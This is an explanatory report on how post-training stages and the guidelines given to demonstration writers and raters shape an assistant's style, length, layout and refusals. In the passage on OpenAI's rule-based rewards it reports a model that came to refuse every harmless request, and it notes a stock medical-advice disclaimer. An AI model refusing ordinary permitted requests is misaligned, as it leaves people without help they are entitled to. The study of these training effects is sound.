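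Researchers have studied output diversity at more training checkpoints than they have studied style. Diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. It is related to style because a model with strong stylistic habits tends to repeat itself, but answers can vary in content and still share a distinctive style.

The most detailed comparison is by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They studied two versions of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters. The Think version learns to reason at length before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly. They drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, from summaries and mathematics to short stories, and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning, excluding the reasoning.

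| Change in diversity, as a share of the base model's | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Diversity remaining | 38% | 34% |

The Think and Instruct versions went through the same kinds of training in the same order and ended with nearly the same diversity, but they lost it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the data. Two models wrote all of the Think version's 2.3 million demonstrations, while the Instruct version's came from a broader mixture of sources. If they are right, how much SFT reduces a model's diversity depends heavily on whose answers the model imitates.

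The Instruct version's SFT started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, which complicates the table. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. The further demonstrations brought back 24 points, for a net loss of 38%. Demonstrations can therefore widen a model's range as well as narrow it, at least when they come from more varied sources than the earlier ones did. Qiu and colleagues used the Instruct checkpoints, so their results for OLMo's SFT stage combine the effects of two successive rounds of demonstrations.

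DPO also had more diversity to remove in the Instruct version. Karouzos and colleagues attribute its larger effect to this, but that can't be the whole reason, because DPO removed more than a third of the Instruct version's diversity and only about a tenth of what the Think version still had. The developers also used different comparisons for the Instruct version, turning off the reasoning and adding longer conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged.

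*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that each stage inherits the results of the one before, so a single sequence of checkpoints can't show what a stage does by itself. To avoid this problem, the study compares models trained along five paths, such as SFT then DPO, or SFT then reinforcement learning then DPO. It also uses balanced data before the final stage, so that most models enter that stage with no strong leaning either way. The study concerns values, but the same design would work just as well for style. A researcher could start DPO from several SFT models that use lists at different rates, give each the same comparisons, and measure how much their final rates depend on their starting rates.

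The losses in the table are in variety of meaning; variety of wording held steady or rose. On story prompts, the Think version's score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so its stories described more similar things, but its score for variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The base model's low wording score may be partly due to the sampling settings, which were more cautious than its developers recommend and can make a base model repeat itself. Even with that caveat, the 62% measures only variety of meaning, so it isn't the share of style that comes from demonstrations.

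A separate set of models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. But a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% for the finished Think and Instruct versions. So this kind of reinforcement learning alone did not narrow the models much or teach them to write the polished stories the judge preferred.

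### When the two answers are too alike

If SFT often does more than preference optimisation, the reason may be the comparisons rather than the method. Bhatia and colleagues argue this for values, because the chosen and rejected answers in standard datasets take similar stances. By contrast, SFT quickly changed the stances of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that they trained on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot. The share of its immigration answers that were neutral rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. About 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral.

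Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of demonstrations generated by a language model, instead raised supportive answers by 15 points and barely increased neutral ones. About 67% of the relevant Alpaca answers were supportive. In both cases, the model moved towards the most common stance in its demonstrations, although neither dataset's creators had set out to teach a stance.

The paper then says that preference optimisation has little or no effect on stances, but its figures are less clear. The table gives the change in the share of supportive answers after training on the UltraFeedback comparisons. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used for RLHF, and SimPO is a method similar to DPO that needs no reference model.

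| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 points | +7 points | +11 points |
| Immigration | +11 points | +2 points | +18 points |
| Climate change | +20 points | +1 point | +27 points |

On immigration, SimPO produced an 18-point change, compared with 15 points from SFT on Alpaca. The largest change in the table, 27 points, is about 70% of the largest SFT effect mentioned above, although the topics differ. It would be fair to call these effects smaller than those of SFT on WildChat, but not "minimal", at least for PPO and SimPO.

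Another puzzle is why stances moved this much when the two answers in each pair rarely differed in stance. Style could explain this. Raters and judges tend to favour confident answers over hedged ones, and a model that learns to hedge less will give fewer neutral answers. Bhatia and colleagues don't test this explanation, but PPO and SimPO did mostly turn neutral answers into supportive ones, and the share of opposing answers hardly changed.

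To test the role of contrast, the researchers built pairs of answers for 9,453 prompts, with one answer in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it. When they marked the supportive answers as chosen, DPO increased support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15, while PPO had no effect. When they marked the opposing answers as chosen, PPO reduced support by 2 points, and DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, because the SFT model it started from rarely opposed immigration.

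Contrast between the answers is therefore necessary for a direct effect, but not sufficient. The researchers attribute PPO's result to the penalty for diverging from the reference model, and PPO did move stances further when β, the weight of that penalty, was smaller. When an experiment shows no effect from preference optimisation, the reason may only be that β was large.

Style should behave differently from stance in ordinary training. Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs in the standard preference datasets differ mainly in verbosity, tone and writing style, with little contrast in values. If that lack of contrast is why preference optimisation can leave opinions unchanged, length and layout should still change. The growth in length under RLHF fits this prediction, as does the increase in bold text and lists that Zhang and colleagues measured after DPO. The claim that SFT sets the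 values is therefore not evidence that it also sets the style.

In a preference pair, two answers sampled from the same SFT model share most of that model's habits, while answers from different models differ in many habits, including some that nobody cares about. OLMo 3's comparisons rely heavily on the method of Geng and colleagues, which pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's. If the stronger model uses more headers, DPO will reward headers, whether or not any person prefers them. A change at OLMo 3's DPO stage is therefore evidence of what those comparisons rewarded rather than of what human raters like.

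### Habits that open models lack

Checkpoint studies can only trace habits that the open models have. *Not X, but When* (2026) studies a Mandarin version of the "not X, but Y" construction, which many readers associate with AI prose. The construction occurred 0.94 times per 10,000 characters in human writing and between 2.4 and 8.7 times in text from models that companies offer through their own interfaces.

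The researchers then looked for the habit in 12 public checkpoints from five families, including Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, all with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ten of the 12 used the construction less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, at most about half the human rate. The habit is too rare in these checkpoints to identify which stage made it common in the commercial models. Those models may have acquired it from different demonstrations, different comparisons or heavier optimisation.

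Anand and colleagues averaged the difference in internal activity between a finished model and its base version, then removed that difference while the finished model wrote. In seven of the 11 models tested, this cut the share of texts that Pangram flagged by 73 to 98 percentage points, with some loss of quality. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The method worked least well on Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, where the share fell by only about 6 points.

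Detectors flagged nearly all of these two models' unaltered texts, so both have an AI-like style. But their training seems to have produced it in a form that one adjustment can't remove, whereas one adjustment can remove it from most of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in the study. Researchers rely on OLMo and Tülu because the Allen Institute publishes their intermediate checkpoints, not because they are typical. A single SFT checkpoint from a widely used commercial assistant would test the pattern better than more measurements of these two models.

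## What are demonstration writers and raters told about style?

Companies rarely publish their guidelines, and the ones that have become public contain little about style. The most detailed rules for writers include direct instructions, such as to be friendly and to break long answers into paragraphs. Raters are usually told either to treat style as one criterion, ranked below truth and safety, or to follow their own taste. Hardly any guidelines cover how an answer should begin or end, although openings and closings are among the features that best distinguish models.

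### Separate rules for writing and ranking

In OpenAssistant, an open project run by the non-profit LAION, volunteers wrote both sides of conversations between a user and an assistant and ranked the assistant's replies. The project offers the clearest comparison because its organisers wrote separate rules for writing and ranking.

LAION's *Guidelines* tell anyone writing as the assistant to be polite, to "talk in a friendly and approachable manner" and to keep a consistent style. Replies should be concise but include relevant detail. Longer replies need paragraphs and line breaks, and lists, tables and code should use Markdown, the simple markup that chat websites turn into formatting. Writers mustn't leave typos, use unexplained jargon or paste in unedited text from ChatGPT.

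The instructions for medicine, law and other risky subjects come close to dictating a stock disclaimer. Writers must mention the dangers, say that a language model can be wrong, and tell the user not to act on the reply without a professional's opinion.

Under these rules, a volunteer answering our pupil at a new school would write a friendly, fairly brief reply. The volunteer would decide whether the reply needs a list and would format any list in Markdown. The rules don't require a sympathetic opening or a closing offer of more help.

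Raters get a different list, which puts factual accuracy and helpfulness first. They should then penalise replies that lack adequate warnings, are hard to read because of poor formatting, or obscure the information with superfluous details. LAION also tells them not to rank replies by length, presumably because it expected some raters to do so.

The ranking rules don't mention friendliness. But under them, raters judge how well replies follow the guidelines, which include everything LAION asked of writers. A conscientious rater would therefore mark down a curt reply. This overlap makes it harder to tell whether an assistant's habit came from the instructions for writers or those for raters, even though LAION wrote the two sets separately.

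### Which answer would you rather get?

OpenAI gave its InstructGPT contractors one set of instructions for writing demonstrations and comparing answers. The published excerpt defines a helpful answer partly as one that uses clear language, isn't "overly long or rambling", and doesn't repeat information from the question. It doesn't mention lists, headings or bold text. It tells raters to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

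The excerpt comes from the instructions for the final evaluation of the models. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truth and harmlessness first in the evaluation. The instructions also changed in other ways during the project, so the published text is an imperfect guide to the ones that shaped InstructGPT.

*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) is a much shorter adaptation of part of OpenAI's text. Raters move a slider from 1 (the first answer is much better) to 8 (the second is much better). The scale has no midpoint, so a rater who sees a tie must still lean one way by choosing 4 or 5. The instructions define the better answer as "whatever answer you personally find more useful".

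Lambert warns raters about answers that stop mid-sentence, promise to do a task without doing it, or drift into an invented conversation between a human and an AI. The instructions keep OpenAI's request that raters use their personal preference but drop its warning about long answers. Any preference about length, layout or warmth in the resulting labels would have to come from the raters.

It is often unclear whose taste raters should apply. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, who can extend the designers' judgement to new cases, supply independent evidence about what is good, or exercise some authority of their own as representatives of the public. OpenAI's researchers wanted raters to have the first role, since they wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences". In a 2022 paper, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters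 interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter the raters by agreement.

Neither company kept strictly to one role. OpenAI also asked contractors to assess their own ability to spot sensitive speech about different groups, and Anthropic discussed hard cases with raters on Slack. Coyne argues that a rater told only to make answers "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why raters often disagree.

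Instructions about style are similarly vague. One rater might take "clear language" to mean bullet points, while another might take it to mean a plain paragraph. Raters in the Community Alignment dataset disagreed about this choice.

### Apple's 170 pages

Longer guidelines can remove some of this freedom. *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines*, an article in the trade publication *Search Engine Land*, summarises a confidential 170-page Apple document for raters (version 3.3, January 2025) that an anonymous source gave the publication. The document concerns a digital assistant, which the publication suspects is Apple Intelligence, though it could be Siri.

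Raters first score each answer separately for following instructions, language, concision, truthfulness, harmfulness and overall satisfaction. Concision covers length and distractions such as anecdotes, repetition and jargon. A long answer can be "good" if all of it is relevant. The language score includes whether spelling, idiom, punctuation and tone suit the user's country, so "color" is a fault in an answer for a British user. Formatting counts towards overall satisfaction, and examples of good structure include clean bullet points and numbered lists.

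Apple's rating software enforces part of this. If a rater tries to give the top satisfaction score to a badly written or overly verbose answer, the software shows an error and blocks the submission, even if the rater enjoyed reading the answer.

Raters then compare two answers. They should always prefer truthful and safe answers to misleading or harmful ones, however eloquent or well formatted those are. Search Engine Land also reports that an emotionally aware answer might outrank a perfectly accurate one if it serves the user better. The two rules are compatible only if the emotionally aware answer is also truthful. Apple suggests that raters ask which answer they would rather receive as the user, which is nearly the question OpenAI had used.

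Other developers have tried to take length out of the overall judgement. For *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, about 200 people in the US scored answers separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The guidelines define every level of every score. A rater can record that an answer is wordy without deciding whether wordiness is good, and engineers can decide that later. In an earlier project on summaries, OpenAI's researchers made length part of the task itself. Coyne notes that they wanted the best possible summaries of fewer than 48 tokens.

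### A fixed sentence for medical questions

Writers and raters get the most exact instructions about refusals and warnings. The data company Surge AI, which hires contractors to train other companies' models, left an 83-page document called "Updated Safety Guidance" open to anyone with the link. The magazine *Inc.* found the document and described it in *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025).

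For medical advice, Surge tells workers to "serve a punt disclaimer" and supplies the wording: "I am not able to provide medical advice, please consult a healthcare professional." If many writers paste this sentence into their demonstrations, SFT will raise the probability of every word in it. LAION instead tells writers not to dodge questions and to give verified information with a warning, which would produce a very different reply.

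Most of Surge's other examples concern what a chatbot may discuss, but some also affect how it answers. It can give a "general, high-level explanation" of how people break into office buildings, and if a user asks for a joke about gay people, it should offer one that doesn't insult them. In the introduction, Surge says that most of the changes let chatbots do more than before, and warns workers who keep marking acceptable answers as unsafe that they may be "overthinking it". The guidance covers both how to judge answers and what a good answer contains.

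Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research, but it was last updated on 16 July 2024, a year before the magazine's report. Surge's customers include Google and OpenAI, and Futurism, a technology news site, reports that Surge's contractors also train Anthropic's Claude. Neither outlet links the guidance to a particular model.

Meta's published instructions for Llama 2 are much less specific. The company asked writers for answers that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, with harmlessness first when a prompt was risky. The demonstration that answered a request for a brutal roast with a short lecture fits those instructions, but a one-line refusal would too. Meta also showed writers examples of bad answers but has published only a summary of their categories, so the lecturing tone could have come from those examples or from the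 writer.

### The guidelines side by side

In the table, "ordered" means workers must produce the feature, "criterion" means they weigh it along with other qualities, and "taste" means they decide for themselves. A dash means the public text has no instruction on the subject. The rows for Apple and Surge are based on journalists' summaries, which may leave things out.

| Guidelines | Length | Layout | Tone | Openings and closings | Refusals and warnings |
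|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, writers | Ordered: concise, with relevant detail | Ordered: paragraph breaks in longer replies; Markdown for lists, tables and code | Ordered: polite, friendly, consistent | – | Ordered: warn about risky subjects; don't dodge questions |
| LAION, raters | Criterion: penalise padding, ignore length itself | Criterion: penalise poor formatting | Criterion, through the writers' rules | – | Criterion: penalise missing warnings |
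| Llama 2, writers | – | – | Ordered: clear | – | Ordered: harmlessness first |
| InstructGPT, final evaluation | Criterion: not overly long or rambling | – | Criterion: clear, kind and respectful | Criterion: don't repeat the question's information | Criterion: safer answers usually win |
| Lambert, raters | Taste | Taste | Taste | Taste | Taste |
| Apple's raters, from Search Engine Land | Criterion, with no top score for overly verbose answers | Criterion: clean structure | Criterion: natural for the user's country | – | Criterion: decline unsafe requests politely |
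| Surge's workers, from Inc. | – | – | Ordered: jokes must not insult | – | Ordered: fixed disclaimer on medical advice |

The only instruction relevant to openings or closings is OpenAI's advice not to repeat information from the question, which would discourage answers that begin by restating the question. None of these guidelines recommends bold key words, emojis, a compliment to the user or a closing offer. Bullet points have a little more support, since Apple treats clean ones as a sign of good structure and LAION explains how to format them.

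Every set of instructions that addresses length warns against padding or rambling, but the preference labels that researchers have analysed mostly favour longer answers. Those labels mostly come from other projects, so the contrast doesn't prove that raters ignored their instructions.

### Raters who rewrite answers

Some projects ask the same person to rate answers and write them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes raters who chose the better of two answers and could then improve it, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore have three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second, and the rejected one last.

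An edited pair can give much clearer evidence about style than an ordinary one. Suppose a rater likes the model's answer to our pupil but deletes its last line, "Would you like some ideas for starting a conversation?" The two versions are identical up to that point, so in DPO the shared text cancels and the comparison depends only on the closing offer. In an ordinary pair, the rater's dislike of the offer would be mixed with their reactions to every other difference between the answers.

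Meta's engineers also discarded preference pairs with similar answers and trained only on those in which raters had called the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better". A rater's slight preference for one answer's opening line would therefore have had no effect on the model.

According to the *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company Baichuan requires editing when even the best answer falls short of its standards, and uses the edited answers as both demonstrations and preference data. SFT trains on every word of an edited answer, including the words the editor left alone. If a person fixes two sentences in a ten-sentence answer, the other eight were written by a model. Writers' guidelines on tone can affect those eight sentences only if the editor notices something wrong with the sentences.

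For *HelpSteer3* (2025), Nvidia had three to five people comment on each answer and a separate group edit it to follow the comments. A remark such as "too long" in effect became an instruction to an editor. Nvidia left out answers that most commenters considered perfect or useless, so the edits show how people repair middling answers. It used the comments and edits to train models that specialise in giving feedback and editing.

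The related *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) requires raters to justify each answer's helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words, without referring to the other answer, and then explain their preference in 10 to 50 words. These explanations could show whether a rater chose an answer for its layout or its advice, although people don't always know why they prefer something.

### Instructions outside the guidelines

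Even a complete guideline document may be outdated within weeks. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) reports that Apple issued versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its guidelines between September 2024 and January 2025, with no huge changes.

Politico compared Apple's 2024 guidelines for raters with a set from March 2025 and found new instructions on elections, vaccines and other political subjects. In 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, the co-chief executive of TransPerfect, the contractor that employs the raters, says his company received more than 70 updates in a year and that none of them changed any policy. Apple also denies changing its approach. The changes Politico described concern subject matter, so they don't show whether Apple's style rules also changed.

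Many corrections never reach the main guidelines. The data vendor Mercor tells customers in *Writing great instructions* that it most often sees projects record clarifications in a separate spreadsheet. It warns against leaving them all in a Slack channel, where new workers struggle to catch up. Someone who obtains only the guidelines would miss these answers to workers' questions, which may include a manager's comment that replies have too many bullet points.

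The company developing the model may not have seen every instruction either. beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* reproduces a Business Insider report on a Surge spreadsheet of websites that workers should use or avoid while fine-tuning Claude. Workers could use Bloomberg and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but not Reddit or the *New York Times*. Anthropic says that Surge made the list without its involvement. The list doesn't cover style, but workers who read medical journals may write differently from workers who read forums.

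Companies also control style by choosing who does the work. OpenAI scored applicants' sample demonstrations from 1 to 7 and looked for about a 6, along with 75% agreement with its researchers' rankings. Meta's applicants for Llama 2 took four tests, including a timed one on grammar, comprehension and writing style. Another test required them to match the preferences of Meta's team on at least 27 of 31 questions. Once applicants were hired, reviewers checked their demonstrations and could edit them to improve "structure, cohesiveness and style". Meta could therefore favour a style that its guidelines never described, by hiring people who already wrote that way and correcting them when they didn't.

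## Do writers' guidelines predict style better than raters' guidelines?

No published study appears to have tested this directly. Just after SFT, writers' guidelines probably predict an assistant's wording and tone better than raters' guidelines do, because writers apply the rules directly in the demonstrations the model learns from, and people can check that they did. But writers' guidelines can be a very poor predictor of the finished model's style. In the closest experiment, OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), demonstrations taught a model to refuse in a prescribed style 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning that didn't reward this style then reduced the figure to zero. Raters' known biases probably predict length and layout better than either set of guidelines.

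Demonstrations can also have a large influence on an assistant's style even when the writers' guidelines predict little of it. If writers mostly write in their own style, their answers could determine how the assistant sounds even though no guideline describes that style.

### One rule, two routes

Suppose a company wants its assistant to stop ending answers with an offer of more help, like the one at the end of our pupil's reply. It can put a rule against such offers in the writers' guidelines or in the raters'.

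| Step | Possible losses | Possible additions |
|---|---|---|
| A writer turns the guidelines into an answer | Rules the writer forgets or misreads | The writer's own habits |
| SFT imitates the answer | Rare patterns | Overuse of common patterns |
| A rater judges answers under the guidelines | Minor rules, when something else matters more | Personal taste and shortcuts |
| The rater chooses between the answers on offer | Any rule that both answers keep or both break | Features that happen to accompany the better answer |
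| The reward model learns from the choices | Reasons it can't detect | Easier cues, such as length |
| Optimisation raises the reward | Habits the model almost never shows | Exaggerated versions of mild preferences |

A model's style is harder to predict from raters' guidelines than from writers' guidelines. Suppose 90% of the writers' demonstrations follow a rule against ending with an offer, and the other 10% break it. A model that fits these demonstrations well will end about 10% of its answers with an offer.

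Now suppose only the raters have the rule, and the SFT model ends 60% of its answers with an offer. The raters care more about the advice, so when just one of two answers has an offer, they choose the one without it only 60% of the time. With the same guidelines and labels, the formula for preference optimisation predicts that the finished model will make an offer in 50% of its answers if β is 1, but in only 2.5% if β is 0.1.

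You can predict a stylistic habit from the writers' guidelines if you know how well the writers follow them and whether later training changes the habit. To predict it from the raters' guidelines, you need to know how common the habit was before preference training, how much weight raters give the rule, and the value of β.

### Why a choice is hard to check

An editor can check whether a demonstration follows a rule against ending with an offer by reading it. When a rater picks a reply that ends with an offer, the label is the same whether the rater forgot the rule or decided that the reply's better advice outweighed it, which most guidelines allow. The editor therefore needs a large number of choices to tell whether raters follow the rule.

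*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how a team built a large preference dataset, says current data has a fundamental flaw because the labels don't record how the two answers differed. Carelessness is also harder to detect in a rater's choice than in a written answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that unmonitored raters will drift towards choosing at random to save effort, but it assumes this in its model of rater behaviour and did not measure it.

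Mu and colleagues at OpenAI report that they audited a sample of their raters' labels every week and added instructions where the existing ones had gaps, but they missed a serious gap until training was over. They had asked raters to collect varied answers to each prompt without specifying how often the answers to a harmless request should include a needless refusal. Only a third of the harmless prompts had such a refusal for raters to mark down.

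The resulting model refused every harmless request in the evaluation, even though the safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers had to insert refusals from a list of about 50 and train again. The raters' guidelines specified the right behaviour, but the raters had too few chances to choose it in the pairs they compared.

### How far raters agree

Agreement between raters gives a rough idea of how much their guidelines settle. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's kappa:

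κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Most of the studies below use a weighted version, which counts ratings that are close but not identical as partial agreement.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured agreement between raters in two datasets. They found a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, a successor to Nvidia's HelpSteer with three to five people per pair. Raters clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. People working on the same task often want different styles. In samples of the disputed pairs, length was a cause of disagreement in 38% for MultiPref and 44% for HelpSteer2, and formatting was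 a cause in 20% and 32%.

Raters' guidelines can still help predict style when raters disagree, because random disagreements largely cancel out over many thousands of labels. This leaves a weaker version of the average preference, which optimisation can strengthen again. Disagreement hurts prediction more when it follows a pattern that the guidelines don't mention. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the order of the answers and their surface wording as examples, and argues that people often have no settled preference and construct one when asked. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also raises the possibility that a rater's state changes during a session and distorts the labels.

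In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset. Each person scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose between the same answers in pairs. Agreement between people was similar for scores (0.48) and choices (0.43), so the study does not support the common belief that choices are more reliable.

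However, a person's preference when scoring responses matched their preference when choosing between them only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, and reversals made up about 12% of cases. Some people might have changed their minds even if the format had stayed the same, which the study didn't test. The instructions were also deliberately vague about what "quality" meant. Still, two companies with identical guidelines could collect noticeably different labels if one asked for scores and the other for choices.

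### Detailed rules can agree on the wrong thing

A company can raise agreement by making its guidelines more specific. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when several groups do this separately. Six pairs of researchers received the same chatbot replies and the same short definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Each pair scored replies, discussed its disagreements and wrote guidelines for other people to use.

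Two of the pairs had to keep rescoring the same replies until their average kappa passed 0.7. Both succeeded, but they settled on different rules. For information content, one pair looked at how specific a reply was, while the other counted its sentences and checked whether it was correct.

Crowd workers who had passed a test of agreement with the researchers then used the guidelines. Even so, agreement on information content was only 0.09 among workers using the first pair's guidelines, 0.20 among those using the second pair's, and 0.13 between the two groups. On humanlikeness, agreement was 0.19 and 0.30 within the two groups but only 0.09 between them.

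A broad term such as "informative" is therefore a weak predictor of the style raters will reward. The rule about counting sentences is a better predictor, because it plainly favours longer answers. Counting sentences is a poor way to measure information, but the rule can still have a very predictable effect on style if raters follow it closely.

### When confidence passes for accuracy

Raters may reward a style while trying to judge something else. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed several language models to answer authoritatively or cautiously, and in simple or complex language. One group of crowd workers scored the overall quality of the answers, another looked for specific errors, and a third judged how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

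The workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. Better answers may have seemed more confident, which would also produce a correlation, but the missed errors suggest that at least some of the effect came from tone.

Apple's guidelines put truth above eloquence. If raters who follow this rule mistake confidence for truth, training on their ratings could make an assistant sound more confident, which nobody would expect from reading the rule. Hosking and colleagues offer some early evidence of this effect in models. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality, but the two models also differed in many other ways.

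Raters judge features more reliably when they can see them. Hosking and colleagues measured agreement on another scale that runs up to 1, and found 0.94 for whether an answer was a refusal but only 0.64 for whether it was factually wrong. They also showed workers some answers to the wrong prompt. Workers rightly called these irrelevant but also rated them less factual, perhaps because the answers made a bad impression overall. Their judgements of formatting, repetition and refusal weren't affected. A rule for raters about a visible feature might therefore predict style quite well, provided that the answers differ in that feature.

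Even then, the reward model has to learn the preference. In *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026), a reward model matched the majority of human judges in 71.4% of cases, and the paper suggests that biases towards length, style and fluency may explain part of the disagreement. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes rewordings that keep an answer's meaning but reverse the reward model's preference. *Llama 2* reports that reward models can quickly become less accurate as the assistant's answers change, so Meta gathered new comparisons before each round of training.

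When raters disagree about a feature, the reward model's scores also obscure that disagreement. In one test in *Diverging Preferences*, the model scored one answer above the other by an average of 1.57 points where HelpSteer2's raters agreed, and still by 1.34 points where they strongly preferred opposite answers.

### OpenAI's experiment with refusals

Mu and colleagues used an exact and visible rule for requests that call for a firm refusal. The model should apologise briefly, say that it can't help, and stop. Judging the user, citing a policy or adding other content counts as a fault.

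The researchers applied the rule in two ways. A language model wrote ideal refusals, which served as demonstrations. During reinforcement learning, another model checked each new answer for features such as an apology or a judgemental remark, and the researchers added a weighted sum of the results to the ordinary reward for helpfulness. In some runs they left out the demonstrations, the added reward or both, which made the study close to a crossed experiment.

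| Ideal refusals among the demonstrations | Rule in the reward | Prescribed style after SFT | Prescribed style after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 56% | 0% |
| No | Yes | 0% | 62% |
| Yes | Yes | 56% | 77% |

The second row is the strongest evidence against relying on writers' guidelines. The demonstrations worked, but training with a reward that didn't include the rule then undid their effect. The model in the third row had no ideal refusals in its SFT data but learned to write them most of the time. Demonstrations still helped, since including the rule in the reward worked better with them than without them.

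A single extra sentence makes a refusal fail this measure, so the model in the second row may have kept the apology but failed by adding advice. The measure also counts any answer that complies with the request as a failure, so it mixes style with willingness to refuse. The first row is an imperfect control because that model's reinforcement learning included no prompts about unsafe subjects.

More importantly, the rule in the reward scored every answer directly, whereas a rule for raters can be lost in human judgement, in the paired comparisons or in the reward model. The table shows how much a raters' rule could do if none of it were lost before optimisation.

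In a separate run, human raters who had worked under similar instructions for months scored four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7, following detailed guidance for each score. They tried to make the four answers as different as possible and also supplied an ideal answer, either by writing one or copying one of the four. The model used the prescribed style in 54% of refusals after SFT and 94% after reinforcement learning.

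So a human-labelled reward model can convey a visible rule very well. But the same people supplied the demonstrations and the scores under the same policy, so this run can't show how much each set of guidelines contributed to the result.

The researchers also changed things that no guideline mentions. When they cut the human data to 518 answers, the model used the prescribed style about 1% of the time, both after SFT and after reinforcement learning. When they set the automatic rule's weights by hand, multiplying them all by ten raised the figure from 3% to 68%. The text of the rule was the same in each case, so someone who had only that text could not have predicted these differences.

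### Habits that no guideline mentions

Writers' guidelines can also fail to predict style when writers add their own habits to the demonstrations, though some of these habits turn out to come from the examples in the guidelines.

*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets of questions that crowd workers wrote to test language models. On average, 73% of the example questions in a dataset's instructions shared one pattern of wording, and so did 61% of the questions workers then wrote. In one dataset about the duration of events, every example in the instructions used "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions, although they could have asked "for how much time" or "what is the duration".

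Some patterns might be common because they suit the task, so Parmar and colleagues ran an experiment with ten graduate students. Examples raised the share of their questions about duration that used "how long" from 38% to 68%. In a task about names and references, examples raised the share of questions starting with "What is the name" from 8% to 32%. The experiment was small, and writing a short question is very different from writing an assistant's answer. But the results suggest that anyone using writers' guidelines to predict style should read the examples at least as closely as the rules, though companies seldom publish the examples.

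Other habits may be hard to put into words. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, asked 16 people to get a model to write emails the way they wanted. Participants could write and refine their own instructions for GPT-4. They also supplied four sample emails, often by heavily editing a GPT-4 draft.

In blind comparisons, emails a model wrote from participants' own instructions won 47% of the time. Emails from a much smaller model, Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on the four samples, won 56%. With about 128 comparisons for each method, the gap between these two could be chance. The researchers' method, DITTO, which treats the samples as better than anything the model writes, won 69%. Many participants had prompted models before, but they still couldn't describe what they wanted well enough to match DITTO.

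One of the researchers also compared four demonstrations with up to 500 preference labels. Labels on pairs of answers from the original model brought almost no improvement, because none of the answers resembled the emails this person wanted. Labels worked better on pairs from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, but even 500 of them didn't match DITTO with four demonstrations. The test covered one person's style and one small model, and DITTO turns demonstrations into comparisons, so the result doesn't clearly favor SFT. But it shows that a few examples can specify a style that raters would rarely get the chance to choose.

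Raters also add habits that aren't in their guidelines. Some of OpenAI's raters favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Unlike writers, raters can only favour what the model already produces.

### Length and layout

Raters' known preference for long, structured answers might predict the length and layout of an assistant's answers better than either set of guidelines. For many assistants, a good guess would have been that their answers would be longer than the guidelines suggest and use more bullet points.

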